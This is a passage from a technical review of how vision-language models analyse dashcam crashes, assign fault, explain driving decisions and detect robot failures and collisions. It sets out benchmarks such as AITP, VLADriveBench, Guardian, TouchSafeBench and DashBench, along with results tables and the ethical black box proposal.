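| InternVL3 8B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 72.2 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fine-tuned | 76.0 | 76.3 | 63.2 | 83.9 |
| People | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |

Only LLaVA-NeXT-Video was much worse at explaining than at describing, and both InternVL3 models were better at explaining. The difference in performance between models and people is far larger than the difference between the two kinds of question.

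Every model also answered questions about fault more accurately than questions about who was involved. The fine-tuned 7B model scored 83.9% on fault but only 63.2% on the parties involved. A model that cannot reliably identify the road users in a crash has a weak basis for blaming one of them. Gan and colleagues suggest that fault became easier after fine-tuning because similar causes recur in the training examples. Fine-tuning left the model's vision encoder unchanged, so the model may have learned which answers are common.

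The scores for ordering events are not very reliable. The published error counts imply that the test had only 21 such questions, so InternVL3 8B's 85.7% is 18 right answers. The models usually received very few images from clips of up to about 70 seconds, and those images could easily miss the impact. InternVL3 may also have had an advantage, because a larger model from the same family drafted the descriptions and wrote the questions. People substantially corrected nearly 90% of its drafts. All the models tested are small, open ones from 2024 and 2025, so we cannot tell from these results how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would do.

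### Assigning responsibility

Gan and colleagues describe their fault answers as expert judgements based on what is visible, not as legal truth. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *AITP*, try to get closer to a legal judgement. They labelled each of 6,254 videos with one of three outcomes: one party is mainly responsible (more than 70% of the fault), two share responsibility equally (roughly 50% to 60% each), or there was no accident. Three annotators judged each video and took disagreements to traffic safety specialists.

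AITP is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 8B, from 2025. It first decides whether a video shows an accident, then identifies the accident's type, time, place, facts and cause, and finally assigns responsibility. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes on the April 2026 test. The last row is calculated from the mix of videos.

| Model | Accident videos | Other videos | All |
|---|---|---|---|
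| Kimi-VL | 6.4 | 97.3 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3n | 7.6 | 98.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.0 | 99.4 | 49.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 33.8 | 98.0 | 58.8 |
| AITP | 72.2 | 81.2 | 75.7 |
| Always answering "no accident" | 0 | 100 | 39 |

The general models rarely judged responsibility because they mostly failed to detect the accident. AITP detected far more accidents, but it also assigned fault in nearly one in five of the videos that had no accident. Zhou and Zhang consider these false alarms acceptable because missing an accident is generally worse. That may be reasonable when a person reviews every alert, but not when the output is a finding of fault.

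AITP scored 72.2% on accident videos whether or not it worked step by step. The steps only reduced false accusations. Most of AITP's advantage over the original Qwen3-VL came from fine-tuning.

An optional component looks up traffic law. It converts AITP's description of the facts and cause into a list of numbers, q, and compares it with a similar list, z, for each clause in a legal database:

Score of clause i = (q · zᵢ) / τ

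The dot product q · zᵢ is larger when the two texts are more alike, and τ is a constant that scales the scores. Adding the best-matching clauses to the prompt raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The search also starts from the model's own description, so if that description wrongly places a pedestrian outside a crossing, the search will probably retrieve a rule against the pedestrian.

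In one example, AITP finds a pedestrian mainly responsible and cites "Article 62", which requires pedestrians to use a crossing where there is one. The citation makes the answer easier to check, but it is useful only if that law applies where the crash happened. Traffic rules differ even within one country, so the same recorded manoeuvre could be legal in one place and illegal in another. In most of the United States, for example, drivers may usually turn right on red after stopping, but in New York City they may do so only where a sign allows it.

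The consequences of sharing fault also vary. An injured person who was half at fault can generally still recover half of their losses in California, but would usually recover nothing in Maryland. "Shared equally" is therefore an incomplete legal answer, and a model needs the place, the date and the kind of case to give a complete one. It would be safer to have the model list the facts that matter under a named rule, such as the colour of the light, and leave the judgement to a person.

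### Causes inside the machine

When investigators suspect a software defect, they can in principle run the but-for test directly by changing the code, replaying the situation and seeing whether the failure happens again. First they need to know which of many components to change. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (November 2026), Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues used language models to narrow this search on Volvo's driverless mining trucks.

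Each investigation starts with a short report from a person and several gigabytes of recorded signals and messages. The person may have written the report minutes after the failure and may have guessed at the cause. The system first separates any guess from the observed symptoms. It then finds the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and condenses the recording into a timeline of events and a summary of each subsystem's state.

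Up to five agents then analyse this evidence separately. One builds a fault tree, which traces the failure back through the combinations of conditions that could have produced it. Others look for alternative explanations, trace through the code, and check recent code changes. Only the fifth agent receives the person's guess, and it must look for evidence for and against that guess. The system merges similar explanations and ranks them, giving more weight to those that several agents reached independently.

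The researchers tested this on 12 past incidents, with every agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. They compared it with a single agent that used the same model and tools, and hid the eventual repair from both.

| Result | Several agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file among the top three explanations | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Faulty file in the first explanation | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

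A difference of two incidents could be chance, as Seegers and colleagues acknowledge. But one case shows why it can help to keep the reporter's guess from an agent. A truck had to stop at the edge of a ramp, which represented a forbidden drop, but in some runs it drove onto the ramp. The person who reported the problem had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so briefly exceeding the limit had switched the search off. All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory. In the larger system, an agent that had not received the theory found the real mechanism, but the system ranked that explanation third because no other agent had found it.

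Discarding all such guesses would also have been a mistake. In another incident, only the agent assigned to check the person's guess produced an explanation that both human experts rated as fully correct.

A system can find the right file without identifying the cause. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repair judged the larger system's explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in only four. In three incidents, the system pointed to a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what went wrong. The engineers did not rate the single agent's explanations, so the study does not show which system explained failures better.

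The timelines were more dependable than the explanations. In eight incidents, both engineers judged the timeline good enough to narrow the search to the right area. In two of those, neither engineer accepted any explanation. Both already knew the answer, which may have made the timelines seem more helpful. The system finds evidence by looking for anomalies, so it can miss a cause that leaves none, such as a message that was never sent. Seegers and colleagues propose future work to test each explanation in simulation, which would check the causes directly instead of relying on how convincing engineers find them.

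### A driving model's own reasons

Some newer driving models write a short explanation before they choose a path, such as "slow down for the pedestrian". If the vehicle stores this text, an investigator might treat it as a record of why the vehicle acted. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether this is justified by running three models, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5, in the CARLA driving simulator.

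The table covers the stretch from 20 to 10 metres before the main object in each scene. The first three columns of figures show how often the text contained a hallucination, and the last three show how often the stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched the model's action. All figures are percentages.

| Scene | ORION, hallucination | R1, hallucination | v1.5, hallucination | ORION, match | R1, match | v1.5, match |
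|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in lane | 59.8 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 82 | 100 | 99 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 55.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 94 | 59 | 56 |
| Stopped car in lane | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92 | 64 | 13 |
| Stopped car in next lane | 39.4 | 39.7 | 11.7 | 100 | 50 | 82 |
| Red light | 1.6 | 18.1 | 10.7 | 83 | 84 | 67 |
| Green light | 11.6 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Stop sign | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 74 | 92 | 100 |

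ORION often described vehicles that were not there, and it contradicted itself in 14.3% of the answers the researchers checked by hand. But its stated intentions usually matched its actions, so an investigator comparing the text with the vehicle's movements would probably judge ORION's explanations the more reliable.

To test whether each model's text affected its driving, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text and left the camera images unchanged. As a control, they put each model's own text back through the same process, which made essentially no difference to the planned path. When they told ORION to stop for a pedestrian on an empty road, it drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. An instruction to maintain speed, which ORION had originally written itself, instead shortened its planned path by 0.43 metres on average. Shuffling the words of that instruction shortened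 the path by 0.42 metres, and replacing every word with "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. The text influenced ORION's driving, but not through its meaning, so ORION's stated reasons do not explain its actions.

Alpamayo v1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. When told to stop for a car that was not there, it travelled about 20 metres less than normal over 5.9 seconds. On one empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four trials while its text mentioned obstacles that did not exist, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, it completed the route every time. This applies the but-for test to the model itself and supports the conclusion that the false text was keeping the car from moving.

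The same influence can be dangerous. When a real pedestrian was near the kerb, the "road is clear" text made v1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it wrote its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, evidently because the obstacle was obvious enough for the images to outweigh the text.

The Alpamayo models were trained on real roads, so the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made them rely on the text more than usual. The effect also varied between versions. On the main test route, telling v1.5 to stop shortened its planned two-second path by 35 to 39 centimetres, while the same instructions changed R1's by only 4 to 7 centimetres. An investigator using logged reasons as evidence of cause would therefore need to repeat the replacement test on the exact version that was driving, preferably with the sensor data from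 the crash.

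## Analysing robot failures and collisions

A car should never touch another road user, but a robot arm has to touch objects to do its work, so contact alone is weak evidence of a failure. A model needs to know what the robot was supposed to do before it can tell a good grasp from a collision, and robots' tasks vary far more than driving does. Pulling a drawer out, for example, is a failure if the robot was instructed to close it. Robots also often work in view of several cameras, some on the arm and some fixed in the room. One camera may show what the arm hides from another, but the model then has to combine the views.

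Public records of robot accidents are scarce. The US federal order that requires crash reports for automated vehicles does not cover robots. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a death in March 2018 in one paragraph and lists the location as "not established". A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, had the operator restart them and watched two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a device that holds parts in place.

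The account mentions no malfunction, so the robot may have been doing its task correctly when it killed the worker. A robot that drops an empty cup, by contrast, has failed at its task without endangering anyone. Most research on robot failures measures failed tasks rather than safety events such as the worker's death, so a model's high score in that research is weak evidence that it would recognise when a robot has struck someone.

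### How a failure analyser works

A failure analyser starts with the robot's instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". It usually breaks the task into subtasks, such as grasping the cup, moving it and letting go. For each subtask, the model receives images from before and after the robot moved, often from several cameras, and classifies the subtask as a success or failure. Some systems also pick the type of failure from a fixed list. Many write an explanation, for example that the gripper closed beside the cup.

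Two earlier systems, REFLECT (2023) and AHA (2024), set this pattern. Liu, Bahety and Song designed REFLECT to have a language model explain failures from summaries of the robot's sensor data. For AHA, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned a multimodal model on seven types of simulated failure, such as an incomplete grasp or the wrong target object.

Before-and-after images work well when the result of a task stays visible, but they are much less suited to safety events. If a robot arm knocks someone's shoulder while reaching for a plate and the person steps back, the collision may not appear in either image, and the task would still be correctly judged a success.

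### Guardian and its manufactured failures

Most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, because letting robots fail repeatedly is slow and can be dangerous. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) therefore automatically turns successful demonstrations into failed ones.

Each simulated failure is a successful run with the robot's movements changed in one randomly chosen subtask, and the runs cover 52 tasks. In some failures, the gripper reaches the object but never closes, or closes in slightly the wrong place. In others, the robot handles the wrong object or leaves the right one in the wrong position.

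The researchers could not change the robot's movements in real recordings, so they created failure examples by changing the instruction or the images. Sometimes they rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched the images. In other cases, they kept the instruction and replaced the "after" image with the "before" image, as if the robot had achieved nothing. They also created extra success examples by swapping the two images, which turns "open drawer" into "close drawer".

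Guardian also checks plans, which are lists of subtasks for a robot to carry out. To create faulty plans, the researchers substituted a wrong object or destination, reordered or deleted steps, or inserted steps that contradicted each other. They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, an open model from 2025, on the 30,876 training examples in a dataset of 36,876. For each example in the dataset, they gave a larger model, InternVL3-38B, the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led to that answer.

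To check that the manufactured failures were realistic, the researchers ran an existing robot-control program on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three real failures from each. The mix of failure types was similar to that in the manufactured set. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on three sets of real-world recordings that Guardian had not trained on. Cosmos-Reason2 is an NVIDIA model for reasoning about physical scenes, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same data as Guardian.

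| Model | RoboFail, actions | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, actions | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 | 67 | 77 | 85 | 79 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B, fine-tuned | 82 | 70 | 65 | 83 | 77 |
| Guardian 8B | 86 | 70 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| Number of examples | 153 | 30 | 140 | 140 | 357 |

Guardian matched or narrowly beat GPT-4o on every test. It led by one example on the RoboFail plans and tied on the UR5-Fail actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and had no training on the task, so a current general model might well match or beat Guardian. RoboVQA also includes recordings of human arms, which makes it a less direct test of robot failures.

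Guardian needed both simulated and real training data. Training on simulated failures alone barely changed its average score on UR5-Fail (73% before, 72% after) and lowered its RoboVQA score from 75% to 66%. Adding real recordings raised the scores to 83% and 85%, respectively. Across all the test sets, using several camera views instead of one raised accuracy on actions from 72% to 83%, but accuracy was only 74% when the researchers tiled the views into one picture, as AHA and some other systems do.

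Writing out its reasoning raised Guardian's accuracy from 80% to 83% on actions and from 78% to 84% on plans. Reasoning had made Cosmos-Reason1 less accurate on driving clips, but Guardian's training data included an example of reasoning for every item. Guardian takes 4.3 seconds per answer with reasoning, compared with 0.68 seconds without it.

### Which failures Guardian misses

Guardian found 76% of failed actions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It did best when the failure was plain to see:

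| What went wrong | Share found (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96 |
| Grasp or push slightly off target | 89 |
| Gripper did not close | 86 |
| Wrong object handled | 85 |
| Right object left in the wrong place or state | 61 |

In one missed failure, Guardian correctly detected that a pot had moved to the right-hand burner but not that it was above the burner instead of below it. Failures are hardest to detect when the task looks complete and the model has to compare positions closely.

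The test sets contain about as many failures as successes, but a robot in regular use fails less often. If one action in 20 failed and Guardian's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, only about 31% of the failures it reported would be real.

Guardian also checked a robot while it worked, and the robot could make up to three new attempts after each reported failure. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 45% to 54%. A real robot arm attempted each of three tasks 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times while someone moved or swapped the objects.

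| Checker | Normal runs completed | Disturbed runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, not fine-tuned | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Some of the benefit comes from trying again, since even the untrained checker helped a lot when people interfered. In normal runs the untrained checker did harm, evidently because it could not reliably tell success from failure and interrupted work that was going well.

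### The right movement for the wrong instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on robots that carry out a sensible action other than the one requested. It pairs recordings of successful actions with a different instruction of the same kind. For example, a video of a robot turning a block to the right might be paired with an instruction to turn it left. A viewer can recognise the failure only by comparing the video with the instruction.

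I-FailSense is a fine-tuned version of PaliGemma 2, a small Google model with 3 billion parameters. Three added classifiers use activations from different layers of the model to predict whether the robot succeeded. Each classifier's prediction counts as one vote and the model's written answer counts as two, so the classifiers can overrule the written answer only if all three disagree with it.

Grislain and colleagues report precision and recall for successes, not failures, so a model can have high recall in their tables and still miss many failures. The failure counts below are calculated from their figures. The simulated test used one camera, and the real-robot test used two.

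| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | Failures found | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | GPT-4o | 57.6 | 91 of 97 | 80 of 106 |
| Simulated | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.0 | 40 of 97 | 8 of 106 |
| Simulated | I-FailSense | 90.6 | 84 of 97 | 6 of 106 |
| Real robots | GPT-4o | 58.0 | 131 of 138 | 109 of 138 |
| Real robots | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75.4 | 125 of 138 | 55 of 138 |
| Real robots | I-FailSense | 74.3 | 109 of 138 | 42 of 138 |

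GPT-4o found nearly every failure because it called most recordings failures. I-FailSense was clearly best in simulation, but on real robots it did no better than Qwen2.5-VL, which had received no special training. I-FailSense also needed extra training on real recordings to reach that result. With simulated training alone, it was right 62.0% of the time.

The researchers also report that I-FailSense, which had never trained on failures such as dropped objects, detected 89% of failures in a test modelled on AHA's. The larger AHA model detected 70%. But all 400 examples in that test were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released version of I-FailSense on their three real-world tests, it correctly classified only 43% to 53% of actions.

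### Whether a correct verdict comes with a correct explanation

A model can recognise that a robot failed and still explain the failure wrongly.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures failure detection and explanation separately. Its model, ARMOR, has one output for the verdict on whether the robot failed and another for the explanation. Separate outputs suit the available data because a warehouse's system logs can supply thousands of verdicts automatically, while a person has to write each explanation. For one warehouse dataset, the researchers had 3,000 recordings with only a verdict and 600 with both a verdict and an explanation.

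Separate outputs can contradict each other, so ARMOR works in rounds. In each round, it receives its previous verdict and explanation along with the video and produces new ones. It makes three attempts in parallel and keeps the one with the lowest score for uncertainty:

Uncertainty = H(verdict) + 0.1 × H(explanation)

H is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. ARMOR stops when another round no longer lowers the score. This selects the answer in which the model is most confident, which may be wrong.

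The table compares ARMOR with Claude 3.7, a 2025 Anthropic model given three worked examples. Explanation scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely each explanation matched a reference explanation in meaning.

| Test | Claude 3.7, verdict (%) | ARMOR, verdict (%) | Claude 3.7, explanation | ARMOR, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, simulated | 56.1 | 91.7 | 0.473 | 0.718 |
| ManiSkill, simulated | 62.5 | 99.0 | 0.398 | 0.673 |
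| Sparrow, real warehouse | 65.0 | 73.3 | 0.407 | 0.503 |
| ARMBench, real warehouse | 65.0 | 72.5 | 0.685 | 0.698 |

On ManiSkill, ARMOR's verdicts were almost perfect, but its explanations were weaker. The gap was wider for an earlier version of ARMOR, trained without the rounds. On RLBench, that version gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, nearly as often as the finished model, but its explanations scored only 0.460. Verdict accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of explanation quality. The explanation scores are also less certain than the verdict scores, because Claude 3.7 graded the explanations. They may be lower for failures alone, since half of the test recordings show successes, with no failure to diagnose.

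In one warehouse recording, a robot damaged a book and its cover came off. ARMOR correctly reported a failure in every round, but it attributed the failure first to a collision and then to a misplaced item, and never mentioned the damage. In another example, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL wrote that the robot had moved the object successfully, but then gave a verdict of failure.

ARMOR's rounds reduce contradictions between the verdict and the explanation, mostly by changing the explanation to fit the verdict, which is usually more reliable. Agreement between the two is therefore not independent evidence that either is right.

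Pacaud and colleagues examined 300 of Guardian's written explanations by hand. The verdict matched the conclusion of the reasoning every time. When the verdict was wrong, the first error was usually in the description of the images rather than the reasoning that followed. Descriptions accounted for 75% of the errors on UR5-Fail, 68% on RoboFail and 93% on RoboVQA. The annotators looked for the source of an error only when the verdict was wrong, so the study does not measure how often a correct verdict rested on a false description. An investigator should check the description of the images first, since the reasoning is more likely to be sound.

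### Judging collisions near people

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests safety events directly. Its May 2026 benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses a simulated home in which a four-legged Spot robot follows a person or moves objects near them. The simulator records every contact, so the reference answers do not depend on anyone's judgement.

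The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model trained for spatial reasoning in robotics. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger general models. Each clip consists of images from three moments. In the first task, the model classifies the robot as safe, touching its surroundings (such as a wall or furniture) or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen, generally within a second. The second task involves predicting collisions rather than analysing past ones, but it shows how often the models raise false alarms.

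Each task has 450 clips, 150 for each answer, so always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. The no-danger clips in the second task include 50 close passes, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without hitting anything.

In the table, "onboard" means a camera on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. "All" adds two external cameras, and "map" replaces the camera images with an overhead map of both paths. The F1 scores are for the first task. All figures are percentages.

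| Model | Views | Current state, accuracy | Surroundings, F1 | Person, F1 | Warning, accuracy | Close passes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Onboard | 53.3 | 34.7 | 61.5 | 43.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 58.2 | 43.1 | 72.6 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Map | 42.4 | 20.9 | 39.0 | 50.7 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Onboard | 47.1 | 42.1 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All | 52.7 | 46.4 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 70.0 |
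| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Map | 41.8 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 28.0 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6 | Onboard | 51.1 | 39.8 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6 | All | 47.6 | 39.5 | 47.7 | 41.1 | 34.0 |
| Robotics-ER 1.6 | Map | 36.2 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 46.4 | 6.0 |
| Human expert | Onboard | 61.0 | 34.2 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 46.9 |
| Human expert | All | 75.3 | 60.2 | 88.1 | 76.0 | 22.2 |

No model was close to reliable. Across models and input types, they recognised an average of only 39% of collisions with the person and about 21% of collisions with the surroundings, compared with more than 75% of safe clips. When asked for warnings, the two general models gave one for most close passes if they had camera images. They missed many collisions in progress and predicted many that did not happen.

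Some collisions with the surroundings were hard to see from the onboard cameras, because no camera showed the robot's whole body and a light touch left no mark. With these views, the human expert scored slightly lower on them than GPT-5.5 did. But the models also made avoidable mistakes. In some clips, a wall filled the arm camera's view, and the model reasoned that the robot's body was further back and so could not be touching it. In others, the model did not report contact unless it saw one object push into the other.

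Part of this weakness comes from how the test was scored. In 22 of the 150 clips of contact with the surroundings, the robot also touched the person, but only "surroundings" counted as correct. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the expert nearly always answered "person" for these clips, which was also true.

The false alarm rates are rough, and Wang and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of less than about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5's rate of 77.3% cannot come from 50 clips, but it matches 116 of 150. It may therefore cover all the no-danger clips, in which case it would not be comparable with the other rates.

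### What the extra views changed

The two outside cameras helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro most with contact between the robot and the person, raising their F1 scores by 11 and 18 points, compared with 8 and 4 points for contact with the surroundings. Robotics-ER did slightly worse overall with the extra cameras. The expert improved more than any of the models, but some of the improvement could be due to practice, because the expert had done the onboard clips first.

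The map cut false alarms sharply for all three models, because the paths showed whether the robot was heading towards the person. But it made the models worse at recognising contact, which depends on the shape of the robot's body and on details that a path leaves out. An investigator would therefore want images as well as the map. Replacing ordinary images with depth images, which encode the distance to each point, lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on the current state from 53.3% to 44.4%.

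The clips also give a model less information than an investigator would normally have. For a collision with the person, the three images come from consecutive simulation steps, span less than a tenth of a second and end at the moment of contact, so they show almost no movement and nothing of what happened afterwards. A model with the whole recording might do considerably better.

To test whether the simulated images were the problem, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 100 clips of a real wheeled robot moving among people, filmed by a camera on a participant's head. The robot hit nobody, so they asked instead whether it was within one metre of the participant, or about to be. GPT-5.5 was right about the current distance in 26 of 50 clips, no better than guessing, and about whether the robot was about to come within one metre in 33 of 50.

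GPT-5.5's answers followed almost perfectly from its own estimates of distance and movement, but the estimates were poor. In the first task, its distance estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured distances, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It placed the robot within one metre in six of the 20 images where the robot was more than two metres away. It never reported a contact that had not happened. As with Guardian, the reasoning was consistent but the description of the scene was wrong. Where a robot has recorded its distance from people, the investigator should use that measurement instead of the model's estimate.

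### A flight recorder for robots

Such measurements are available only if the robot recorded them. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and nobody could properly be held responsible.

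Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea of a data recorder for robots into a draft standard for robots designed to interact with people. The recorder stores timestamped records of what the sensors detected, what the control program decided and what the motors did. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Aircraft recorders also overwrite their oldest data, and typically keep 17 to 25 hours of it, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

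The draft standard has a field for each decision and the reason for it, which would be useful to an investigator looking for a cause. But every field in the robot's operating records is optional, apart from housekeeping items such as the time and a checksum, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any camera images or decisions. If a language model wrote the stored reasons, an investigator would still have to test whether they had influenced what the robot did, as with driving models that explain their own actions.

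*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team staged an accident in February 2024 to test the recorder. Volunteers played warehouse workers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift loads. In the scenario, the wearer scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later the wearer went back to work alone, dropped a box on his face and was found unconscious. Two investigators who had not seen the events interviewed the participants and read the log, which held 12 measurements taken a second apart.

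The investigators used the log to determine the cause of the second accident. Every reading fell to zero while the wearer was lifting the box, which they took as clear evidence of a power failure. Zeros could also mean a broken data connection, but the wearer had said that the device stopped responding, and the paramedic had found its arm stiff. The organisers had in fact cut the power as part of the plan.

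The investigators could not establish whether the wearer had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from saving the muscle sensor readings, which would have shown whether he was trying to move. The log also held only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove. The investigators did not use a language model, and one could not have recovered the missing readings.

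The ethical black box is still a research proposal. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions working versions for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO. The researchers also presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a meeting with a UK parliamentary group, according to the University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. The published text is labelled Draft 0.1 and invites comments. *AUDITA* (August 2026) cites the idea as an argument for robot flight recorders and offers a successor for systems in which several AI agents act together. Its record is also meant to help work out how much each party contributed to the harm.

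The law may now create pressure to keep records. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) points out that under European Union rules, missing evidence of how a machine behaved has legal consequences. It also notes that no published safety standard for a specific type of machine covers industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, a group that includes many humanoids.

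## Missed events, invented events and attempts to prevent them

When the robot model Guardian reached a wrong verdict, its first mistake was usually in describing the images. Models make similar mistakes with driving video. They can leave out a hazard, invent a road user, invent an action by a real road user, or describe a collision as a near-miss. Manalu and colleagues found all four errors using DashBench, their November 2026 test of how well models explain dangerous and unusual events in dashcam video.

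| Error | What happened in the clip | The model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hazard | A motorbike rode towards the camera car, against the traffic | CrashChat listed an auto-rickshaw, pedestrians and two motorcycles, but no danger |
| Invented road user | A pedestrian stepped in front of a car at night | InternVL3.5 241B described a cyclist without lights |
| Invented action | A motorbike rode the wrong way | Gemini 3 Flash described an illegal U-turn by a white car that was driving normally |
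| Collision called a near-miss | A car drove into the side of a tram | GLM-4.1V-Thinking described a likely "near-collision" at a wet, busy junction |

Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch. A reviewer who reads about a cyclist can look for one in the clip, but has no reason to look if the model describes only ordinary traffic. One answer can also contain several errors, as when Gemini 3 Flash invented the U-turn and left out the motorbike. The invented cyclist might do little harm in a warning to brake, but in a crash database it would cause a pedestrian case to be recorded as a cycling case.

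Some invented events may come from the prompt. One DashBench prompt gives examples of unusual events, including a car running a red light. When LLaVA-Next-Video received that prompt with a clip of a motorcyclist hitting a car door that had suddenly opened, it described a car running a red light and hitting another vehicle. Investigators who list possible hazards in a prompt therefore risk having the model report one that did not occur.

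### How DashBench works

DashBench has 1,709 clips in 88 categories. Of these, 890 show collisions and the other 819 show events such as skids, wrong-way driving and falling cargo. The clips last 7.7 seconds on average, and the event lasts about 3.5 seconds. Each model receives 16 evenly spaced images from each clip, or about two per second. The researchers kept only clips in which the event was clear from those 16 images, so frame sampling should not be the main reason for the errors.

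Each of the 25 models answers up to five prompts:

1. Say what is unusual in the images.
2. Say what is dangerous in them.
3. Describe them in detail.
4. Decide whether they show an unusual or dangerous event, and give the reason.
5. Read a definition of an unusual event, with examples, then identify any such event in the clip.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares each written answer with a reference answer and accepts it only if the cause, the road users involved and the timing match. To test this, the researchers took 100 answers from each of five models and had three people agree on a verdict for each answer. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with these verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.96, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore a reliable judge of whether two texts describe the same event, but it doesn't receive the video, so it cannot detect mistakes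 in the reference answer.

The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages. The last column shows how often each model answered "yes" to the first part of prompt 4. CrashChat and LLaVA-OV-RS, both specialised for road events, could not reliably produce the format that prompt 4 required.

| Model | Unusual | Dangerous | Describe | Reason | Definition | Average | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
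| GPT-5 | 20.0 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 34.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 18.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 18.9 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-RS | 6.1 | 14.9 | 11.6 | – | 7.5 | 10.0 | – |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 4.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 78.2 |
| CrashChat | 6.8 | 8.8 | 4.3 | – | 3.7 | 5.9 | – |

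GPT-5, a model from August 2025, flagged a problem in 97.8% of the clips but explained it correctly in only 46.5%. More than half of the clips it flagged therefore came with a wrong explanation. Someone who used GPT-5 only to pick out clips would not notice these errors, but copying its explanations into a report would repeat them.

The wording of the prompt affected scores as much as the choice between the two best models. GPT-5 scored 20.0% when asked what was unusual and 46.5% when asked for a decision with a reason. Gemini 3 Flash scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 on the first prompt and 7 points lower on the second, so a comparison using only one prompt could have favoured either model. Nearly every model did worst when told only to describe the images, which is the most natural request for an unfamiliar clip.

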